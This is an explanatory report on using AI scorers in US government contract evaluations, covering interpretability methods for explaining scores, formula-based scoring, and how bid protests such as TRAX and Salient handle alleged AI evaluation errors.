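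Xu and colleagues reproduced the unfair score by adding a bias pattern to the model's activations for a clean answer, and brought an altered answer's score back close to normal by subtracting the pattern from its activations. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The researchers concluded that the pattern is enough to change scores, but did not claim that the bias works only through it.

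### From a few dozen words to a full proposal

None of these studies traced a score on a text close to the length of a full proposal, and there seems to be no published example of circuit tracing at that length. Feldhus and colleagues used sentence pairs, customer reviews and chatbot answers. Vasava and Jiang used news articles, which were longer but still a tiny fraction of the length of a 300-page bid.

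According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. D's seven-page handover plan might contain 3,500 words. A 300-page proposal has perhaps 200,000 tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues found roughly 100 active features for each token, so the full graph would start with about 20 million features. Their usual pruning removes about nine tenths of the items in a graph, which would leave about two million, and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

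Some of the human work can be automated. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related features, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to help interpret the graphs. This could make it practical to analyze longer texts, but attention would still be unexplained, and reviewers would have to trust a second AI's account of the first.

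Feature attribution handles long text better, because the engineer can divide a proposal into a dozen sections. A probe can also handle long text, because it can read the activations at the point where the model picks a score. But a probe tested on short answers might not work on a staffing plan, so the agency would have to retest it on proposals.

### Why a dispute is harder than research

Researchers can treat an explanation of a model's score as a hypothesis and try another explanation method if the first result looks wrong. But in a bid protest, each side would prefer the method whose result helps its case.

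In the page 40 example, the page's Shapley value is 1.1 points. A simpler method is to delete the page from the full proposal, but this lowers the score by only 0.4 because the appendix still names the manager. Both calculations are correct. The agency could cite the larger number to show that the scorer rewarded B for naming a manager, and D's lawyers could cite the smaller one to argue that most of B's lead came from something else.

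For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

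*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a model has made its decision, are unsuitable when the parties' interests conflict. This is because the party that built the system can choose the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, and can also influence the exact shape of the model's decision rule. In the paper's example, two methods applied to the same person's income prediction put the greatest weight on different facts.

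The choice of reference data would matter in bid scoring too. The engineer could compare page 40 with a blank page or with the matching pages from other bids. If the other bids' pages would have earned B a higher score, page 40's contribution would change from positive to negative.

Suppose the company's name affects the scores, and the agency can choose among 20 combinations of explanation method and settings. If each combination has an independent 10% chance of making the name look unimportant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, so the agency could probably find a convenient explanation without falsifying anything.

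Both papers are from 2022, and Bordt and colleagues focused on tables of personal data. Several partial answers have appeared since. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. But an agency that buys a finished model can't do this, and two methods can agree on a wrong explanation. Interventions are a better answer because they check an explanation against a change in the output. Feldhus and colleagues also traced two of their models again with a different method and found largely the same components.

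Methods still disagree, however. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the components of 41 models twice, once with a common attribution method and once by removing the components and measuring the effect. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31.

No algorithm removes the conflict of interest, but an agency can limit its own choices by writing down the method, settings and comparison text before it opens the bids, when it doesn't yet know which company will challenge it. It can also keep every result and let the other side's expert repeat the analysis. Bordt and colleagues recommend testing decisions directly rather than testing explanations of them. For an AI scorer, that means changing one thing in a proposal and scoring it again.

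### What each method could contribute to a legal record

| Method | Access it needs | Can it support a finding? | Can it reveal an unstated criterion? | Can it show equal treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Ability to run the scorer; some versions need the model's files | No, but it can point to the passage that mattered | Only if the engineer isolates the suspected feature | It can show that similar passages earned different credit |
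| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | No | It can show that the information was present | It can flag scores for a person to check |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations and a trained dictionary | No | It can suggest influences nobody had listed | It can suggest differences to test |
| Circuit tracing | The model's files, special software and expert time | No | Sometimes, on short texts | There is no demonstration on full proposals |
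| Switching a feature off | Ability to edit activations | No | It can confirm that a feature affects the score | It can show that a feature affects one bidder's score more |

A finding is a claim about what a proposal contains, which explains the answers in the third column. For example, a reviewer can read D's proposal to check whether it names a handover manager. If the finding is wrong, even a perfect account of the model's computation would not make it true.

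These methods are more useful for finding criteria that the solicitation never announced. Swapping names or rewriting a passage tests only the influences someone has thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal that the scorer responds to mentions of a head office in the capital. The engineer could then change the address in some old proposals and see whether the scores change. A reviewer can understand the address test without accepting anyone's label for a feature.

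To determine whether bidders were treated equally, someone still has to decide whether two offers are equivalent and check how the panel used the scores. If the AI scorer determined the result and the agency has to explain why, repeatedly scoring altered versions of the proposals currently provides better evidence than an attribution graph.

### Letting the model find the evidence and a formula set the score

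An agency can also reduce how much it has to explain. The model extracts facts and quotations from each proposal, and a published formula or a person turns them into a score. For criterion 9, on the handover plan, the formula might be

score = 4 + 2a + 2b + 2c

where a is 1 if the plan covers every handover task in the solicitation, b is 1 if it names a manager, c is 1 if that manager has led a similar handover, and each is 0 otherwise. D covers every task but names nobody, so it gets 6. A named manager would have raised this to 8, and an experienced one to 10. That is a complete explanation of how the facts became a score, and D can check it with a pencil.

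*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) develops a general version of this idea. It turns a rubric into a fixed diagram in which a model, a simple rule or a person judges each criterion. No judgment can draw on another, which should limit halo effects. Predefined operations, such as capping the total if a submission fails a key condition, then combine the results.

The formula does not explain how the model found the facts. If each of the 120 findings rests on three facts and the model gets 1% of them wrong, the evaluation will contain 3.6 wrong facts on average. Each error would usually move a score by two points under the formula. The panel can easily trace such an error once someone notices it, but if the model missed a passage, nothing in the written evaluation will show the omission.

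Some of the questions also require judgment. It is clear whether a bid names a manager, but not whether a handover was "similar", and the model may read B's claim more generously than D's. The VA's 33 yes-or-no questions about furniture did not prevent unequal treatment. The wording also matters, because a model's yes-or-no answer can conflict with its own rating.

The agency has to choose the facts and their weights before bids arrive, and both must fit the solicitation. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) suggests using judges' written rationales as data to discover relevant features. An agency could apply this to past evaluations to see what its panels have valued. A formula will still miss an unexpected strength, such as D's offer to keep the old help desk running in parallel for a month. Officials also can't leave the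 tradeoff against price to the formula, because GAO expects them to look at what the points are based on.

If a person sets the score instead, they can credit D's unexpected offer, but only if the model shows it to them. For the most important criteria, the evaluator should therefore read the whole relevant section. The agency should also test whether the model finds evidence equally well in different kinds of writing. To do this, an official could plant the same 100 facts in polished and plain versions of old proposals. If the model misses 3 in the polished versions and 15 in the plain ones, companies like D will lose credit for things they offered, even though neither the formula nor the evaluator is biased against them.

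## Answering a formal challenge

When Company D learns that it has lost, its lawyers have seen none of the logs, forms and test results described so far. They know only D's proposal, the winner's name and price, and whatever the agency chooses to tell them. If D protests, they gain access to the agency's file in stages, and the quality of the AI record matters at each stage.

### Asking about AI at the debriefing

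The codified FAR requires an agency, at a debriefing, to answer relevant questions about whether it followed the solicitation's procedures and the applicable rules. A question about AI clearly qualifies if the solicitation mentioned AI, as the Special Operations Command notice quoted by Burr & Forman did. D should ask whether any software proposed the weakness under criterion 14, which page the weakness is based on, and who read that page. D would learn more from those questions than from "Did you use AI?", which can easily be answered vaguely. In Defense Department purchases, bidders can also send written follow-up questions within two business days of the debriefing.

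An agency that filled in a form for each finding can answer in minutes, and a good answer may persuade D not to protest. Without the forms, the agency has to guess or refuse to answer. If it guesses that nobody used AI and an access log later shows that someone did, D's lawyers can use the contradiction to attack everything else the agency says. Alan Chvotkin of the law firm Protorae Law expects agencies to tell bidders "a little bit, but not a lot", according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*.

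### Salient's abandoned claim

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency wanted a company to run cloud services for the government's background-investigation system. GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026) explains that 11 companies submitted quotations and the agency chose Omni Fed in June 2025. Salient protested 11 days later. The agency promised to evaluate both quotations again, so GAO dismissed the protest, but the new evaluation produced the same winner:

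| | Salient | Omni Fed (winner) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | High confidence | High confidence |
| Technical approach | Low confidence | High confidence |
| Case study | Low confidence | High confidence |
| Evaluated price | $550,151,834 | $472,230,815 |

Salient protested again, alleging among many other things that the agency had relied on AI instead of its evaluators. The contracting officer attested that "human evaluators" had assessed the quotations, and Salient did not address this in its comments. Under GAO's rules, a protester abandons an argument if its comments ignore the agency's answer, so GAO dismissed the allegation without deciding whether anyone had used AI.

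The agency's answer left room for a follow-up question, because people can assess a quotation while looking at weaknesses that a tool has suggested. Salient could have asked in its comments who drafted each disputed finding and whether software had proposed it.

Salient might have lost even with proof of AI use. GAO assumed for the sake of argument that both of Salient's low ratings should have been high. Salient would then have matched Omni's ratings but cost about $78 million more, and the deciding official had already declined to pay extra for another company with the same ratings as Omni.

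### Protesting without the evidence

GAO dismisses protest allegations that rest on speculation rather than facts. But the agency holds the evidence of AI misuse, which consists of prompts, outputs and access logs, and a bidder's lawyers normally see such documents only after they have filed a protest specific enough to avoid dismissal. GAO may therefore dismiss an allegation based only on suspicion before the company can find out whether it was right.

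D can avoid much of this problem by first protesting the error without alleging who or what made it. Suppose D's debriefing lists this weakness under criterion 14, on security: "The offeror's subcontractor has lost its clearance." D proposed no subcontractor. The error is a complete ground of protest, and D can prove it with its own proposal. If the agency's documents then show that an AI scorer invented the subcontractor, the lawyers can add a new ground, generally within ten days of learning the facts.

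### Producing the documents

Once GAO has admitted D's outside lawyers and any technical consultant they hire under the protective order, the lawyers should ask specifically for the prompt for criterion 14, the raw output for all five companies, the panel's edits and the access log. An agency can more easily resist a request for "all AI records" as too broad.

The agency must also find everything it is supposed to produce. PubKGroup describes a protest by Conley & Associates over an Army contract for equipment support, in which the Army told GAO it had no more documents on one issue. After GAO's third request, the Army found 12, nearly 60 days after Conley had asked for them. GAO rebuked the Army and asked the contracting officer for a sworn statement describing the search and certifying that it was now complete. The delay didn't decide the issue, because the company that won the contract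 could explain the document that had looked most damaging.

Storing AI output in individual evaluators' chat histories makes this kind of trouble more likely. An agency that keeps one index of every run can search it in an afternoon, and its contracting officer can sign such a statement with some confidence.

### Declarations

Agencies often answer a protest with sworn statements from officials. These statements can describe what people did during the evaluation but can't supply a new reason for a score. A general statement such as "Human evaluators assessed the proposals" won't help much once a protester disputes it. A better statement specifies which tool the panel used on which criteria, when the evaluators saw its output, and which pages they read themselves.

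The contracting officer may not know all of this. A panel member could have pasted part of D's proposal into a chatbot without telling anyone, so each evaluator should sign a separate statement. Before the agency files the statements, someone should compare them with the access logs.

The Army used a similar method on a different issue in a protest by TRAX over work at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX alleged that the winner, Southwest Range Services, would end up testing its own affiliates' products. According to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), a contracting officer obtained sworn declarations from two company officers and a list of what the affiliates had delivered to the Defense Department. The Army had staff at the range check whether anything on the list fell under the testing contract. They found no evidence that it did, and GAO rejected the allegation. TRAX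 also said the Army never explained how a false weakness got into its evaluation.

### TRAX at GAO

The Army received three proposals for engineering support for its test centre at White Sands, including one from Southwest Range, which already held the contract. Management and staffing counted for significantly more than continuity of operations, and the non-price factors together counted for significantly more than price.

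| | TRAX | Southwest Range (winner) |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
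| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The Army paid $29,379,838 more for Southwest Range, a premium of 7% over TRAX's price. (GAO gives 6.5%, measured from the winner's price.)

The evaluators assigned TRAX one weakness, which concerned its plan for realigning the existing contractor's staff. They wrote that TRAX would do this by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal referred to "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that the relevant section described no such plan. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness but called the error harmless.

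GAO agreed for two reasons. The source selection authority had listed the weakness among the findings but explained the choice entirely by the strengths of Southwest Range's proposal. The weakness also fell under the less important of the two technical subfactors. GAO did not discuss whether TRAX would have been rated "outstanding" on that subfactor without the weakness.

TRAX also challenged the strengths the Army had credited to the winner, Southwest Range, and GAO checked several against the proposals. One was Southwest Range's plan to keep all the current staff, which TRAX disputed by citing a figure of 97%. GAO read the surrounding pages and found that the figure described the start of the earlier contract, in 2019. For management structure, GAO compared the organisation charts and saw that all of Southwest Range's main departments reported directly to the programme manager, while several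 of TRAX's reported through a deputy. The proposal supported these strengths, regardless of whether a person or an AI tool first suggested them.

GAO's decision does not mention AI. Once GAO had found the error harmless, its origin could not have changed the outcome.

### Whether one false weakness could change the award

In the running example, suppose the panel didn't notice that D had no subcontractor and gave D a 4 under criterion 14. It would have given a 7 without the false weakness.

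| | Company B | Company D as evaluated | Company D corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 14 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Total out of 240 | 182 | 171 | 174 |
| Price | $52.0 million | $48.5 million | $48.5 million |

B's lead shrinks from 11 points to 8. B is still ahead, but the official had to decide whether B's advantages were worth another $3.5 million. The agency's lawyers can't defend that judgment with the totals, so the written decision matters more.

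If the official wrote that B's overnight engineer and named handover manager justified the extra cost, and mentioned the clearance only in a list of findings, the case resembles TRAX and D will probably lose. If the official wrote that D's lost clearance could delay the start of work, and that avoiding this risk was worth $3.5 million, the reason for the award is false and D should win, even though the correction is three points in both cases.

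Many real decisions would fall in between, resting on three reasons, one of which is wrong. GAO resolves doubts about prejudice in the protester's favour, so the agency would be at risk. The agency would be safer if the official had written at the time that the first two reasons were enough by themselves, provided that was true. The same sentence written after the protest would carry little weight.

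Salient's bid cost more than the winner's, so even a tie on quality would not have helped it. D is cheaper than B, so it would only need to match B on quality, or come close enough that the remaining difference wasn't worth $3.5 million.

In the Conley case, the official did rely on an error. The solicitation said the Army would judge one ability using only a bidder's "core" support staff, but the evaluators credited the winner, Valkyrie, for backup staff outside that core. In the tradeoff, the official cited this credit as offsetting one of Conley's strengths. GAO found that the error prejudiced Conley and sustained the protest on this and other grounds.

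A wrong number can also be grounds for a protest. The legal website law.co summarises a Court of Federal Claims protest that raised, among other issues, whether the agency's evaluation of Peraton's level of effort was irrational because it used incorrect labour-hour estimates. An AI tool could easily introduce this kind of error by misreading a staffing table.

GAO's approach can miss the influence of a weakness that the official considered but did not cite, as when the decision discusses only the winner's strengths. The links from findings to ratings recommended earlier would let a reviewer check whether the error had already affected the ratings.

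If D's false weakness came from the AI scorer, D can also argue that the panel may not have checked the scorer's findings. At the 2% error rate assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of the 120 findings would still be false is 91% if the panel checked none of them and 21% if it caught nine errors in ten. A remaining error is therefore about four times as likely if the panel checked nothing. That is a good reason to recheck the other findings, including B's strengths, though it doesn't prove that any of them are wrong.

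### TRAX's lawsuit

TRAX filed suit in the Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026. Its complaint alleges that the mistaken weakness described earlier was probably an AI hallucination that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. According to Federal News Network, TRAX also alleges that the Army told it the source selection authority had used no AI but "refused to say" whether the board had. TRAX argues that this refusal is critical because the source selection authority simply adopted the board's findings, including those on Southwest Range's strengths. It asks the court to order a new evaluation and award decision. The Army declined to comment to Washington Technology. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026, so these remain allegations.

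The weakness itself is poor evidence of AI use. TRAX's proposal contained the word "mirroring", and a tired evaluator could have attached it to the wrong section as easily as a model could. Evaluators made a similar mistake in the Amentum case, when they faulted one of SOS International's answers for a network the company had named in another answer, and GAO did not attribute that mistake to AI. The Army's alleged refusal to answer for the board is more useful to TRAX because it points to a specific gap in the record.

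TRAX also argues that removing the weakness could have changed the award, given the $29.4 million premium. The court can decide this for itself. It recently ordered a new price analysis in an Air Force purchase after finding "a greater than an insubstantial chance" that the protester could win a contract, according to Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract*. But the premium alone is weak evidence. In an earlier dispute between the same two companies over another Army contract, GAO let the Army choose TRAX over Southwest Range's $725 million offer at a premium of almost 8%, Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026) reports.

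### The presumption of regularity and the closed record

Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their duty properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. If the source selection authority signed a statement of independent judgment, a judge will begin by believing it. Judges also presume that the record an agency files is complete. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies now "have to prove a human meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI produced. That overstates the present law, though it may become the practical effect of these cases.

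This presumption protects officials, and it is hard to see why it should protect a model. A court can presume that evaluator 2 read pages 58 to 64 because evaluator 2 signed a form confirming it. A language model is not an official, so if no official claims to have checked a finding, D can argue that there is no official act for the presumption to cover. No court seems to have ruled on this.

D would need much stronger evidence than one wrongly assigned weakness, because people make mistakes too. Sufficient evidence might be an access log showing that a panel approved 120 findings in four minutes, a finding about D that quotes Company C's proposal, or a report that still contains somebody's instructions to a chatbot.

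D may struggle to get such evidence before the judge. In Axiom Resource Management v. United States (2009), a challenge to a military health contract over an alleged conflict of interest, the trial judge let the parties add evidence that had not been before the agency. The Federal Circuit held that this was an error because the judge had not first decided whether the existing record was enough for a proper review. A court that adds evidence too freely risks making its own decision instead of reviewing the agency's.

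Rushing expects most of the news in TRAX's case to come from discovery, the process by which a party obtains evidence from its opponent. Axiom makes that less certain. A protester like TRAX can argue that AI output from the evaluation was part of what the agency considered, so adding it only completes the record. But judges will want some sign that the output exists, and an agency that won't say whether it used AI is withholding that sign. The protester can instead argue that the court can't review the award without knowing what the board did. Courts accepted that argument in Impresa and Pitney Bowes, though for different gaps in the record.

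An agency with good logs can file them at the start and avoid most of the dispute over whether its evaluators must testify, which may otherwise take weeks.

### Running the model again

Both sides may want to rerun the AI scorer. The agency would hope to show that D still scores low, and D would hope to find another invented subcontractor in the output.

If the agency reruns the model and offers the new output as a reason for the old score, it is giving a post hoc rationale, because nobody on the panel had read that output when they agreed on a 4. This is true even if the rerun uses the same model, prompt and settings, since the new output did not exist when the agency made the award.

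A rerun can instead be offered as evidence of how the tool behaves. It can't supply a new reason for the original score, but it may show that the tool is faulty. However, reruns can miss a rare error. Suppose the scorer invents the subcontractor in 2% of runs. The chance that it does not do so once in 50 reruns is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a clean result would not show that the tool is reliable. It would take about 150 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again.

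Either side could also keep rerunning the scorer until it gets the score it wants. If the scorer gives D a 7 or better in a quarter of its runs, ten runs will produce at least one such score about 94% of the time. A rerun is useful only if the parties agree on the number of runs beforehand, use the archived version of the scorer and the original input text, and file every output.

D's consultant would learn little by putting D's proposal into an ordinary chatbot, because its prompt and probably its model differ from those of the agency's scoring system. Uploading B's proposal or the agency's evaluation might also break the protective order.

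If the original output survives, D can check the log to see where the subcontractor came from and hardly needs a rerun. Reruns matter more when the dispute is about what caused a score the AI determined, or when the agency has lost the output. If the output is lost, D has a fair argument under Axiom that the court can't review the award without other evidence.

### Corrective action

An agency can fix a serious error instead of waiting for a ruling. The Federal Circuit confirmed that agencies may, subject to conditions, cancel an award and correct their own mistakes during a lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce's $1.5 Billion Tech Procurement Upheld After Appeal* (2026).

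The right amount of corrective action depends on the cause of the error, which the AI log may reveal:

| What went wrong | What the agency has to redo |
|---|---|
| The file conversion scrambled D's proposal | D's 24 findings, after checking that the other four files converted properly |
| The prompt for criterion 14 added a requirement | Criterion 14 for all five companies |
| The panel approved the AI's findings without reading the proposals | All 120 findings |

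In each case the agency also needs a new comparison and award decision. If it can't tell which of these happened, it has to redo everything or defend a smaller correction that it can't justify. The log also lets the agency explain how the mistake arose, as the Defense Logistics Agency did in the Oakland case reported by Bloomberg Law. An explanation like that is much stronger than saying the software must have made it up.

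The agency may use the AI scorer again during corrective action, since it is making a new decision instead of defending an old one. But the panel knows who won and which finding D disputed, so it would be sensible to have people score the affected criteria for every company before anyone sees new AI output.

A court can block a contract award if the agency's record of its evaluation is poor. Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*, describes a January ruling in favour of Eleit, in which the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the technical evaluation did not contain enough explanation for a judge to review. *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract* (Setty, 2026) covers what appears to be the same case and reports that the court found a "substantial chance" that the protester would have won under a proper evaluation.

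Bidders can also waste a good case by not asking for the right remedy. Noblis proved that the Navy had wrongly relied on the past performance of the winner's parent company, but the $103 million award stood. Bloomberg Government's *Solute's $103 Million Navy Award Stands Despite Evaluation Flaw* (2026) reports that Noblis had not specifically asked for an injunction. If D goes to court over its invented subcontractor, it should ask the judge to stop the contract as well as find the error.

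Corrective action often leaves the winner unchanged, as it did in Salient's case, and the loser may then protest again. The agency should therefore keep the AI output from both evaluations, because D's lawyers will compare them.
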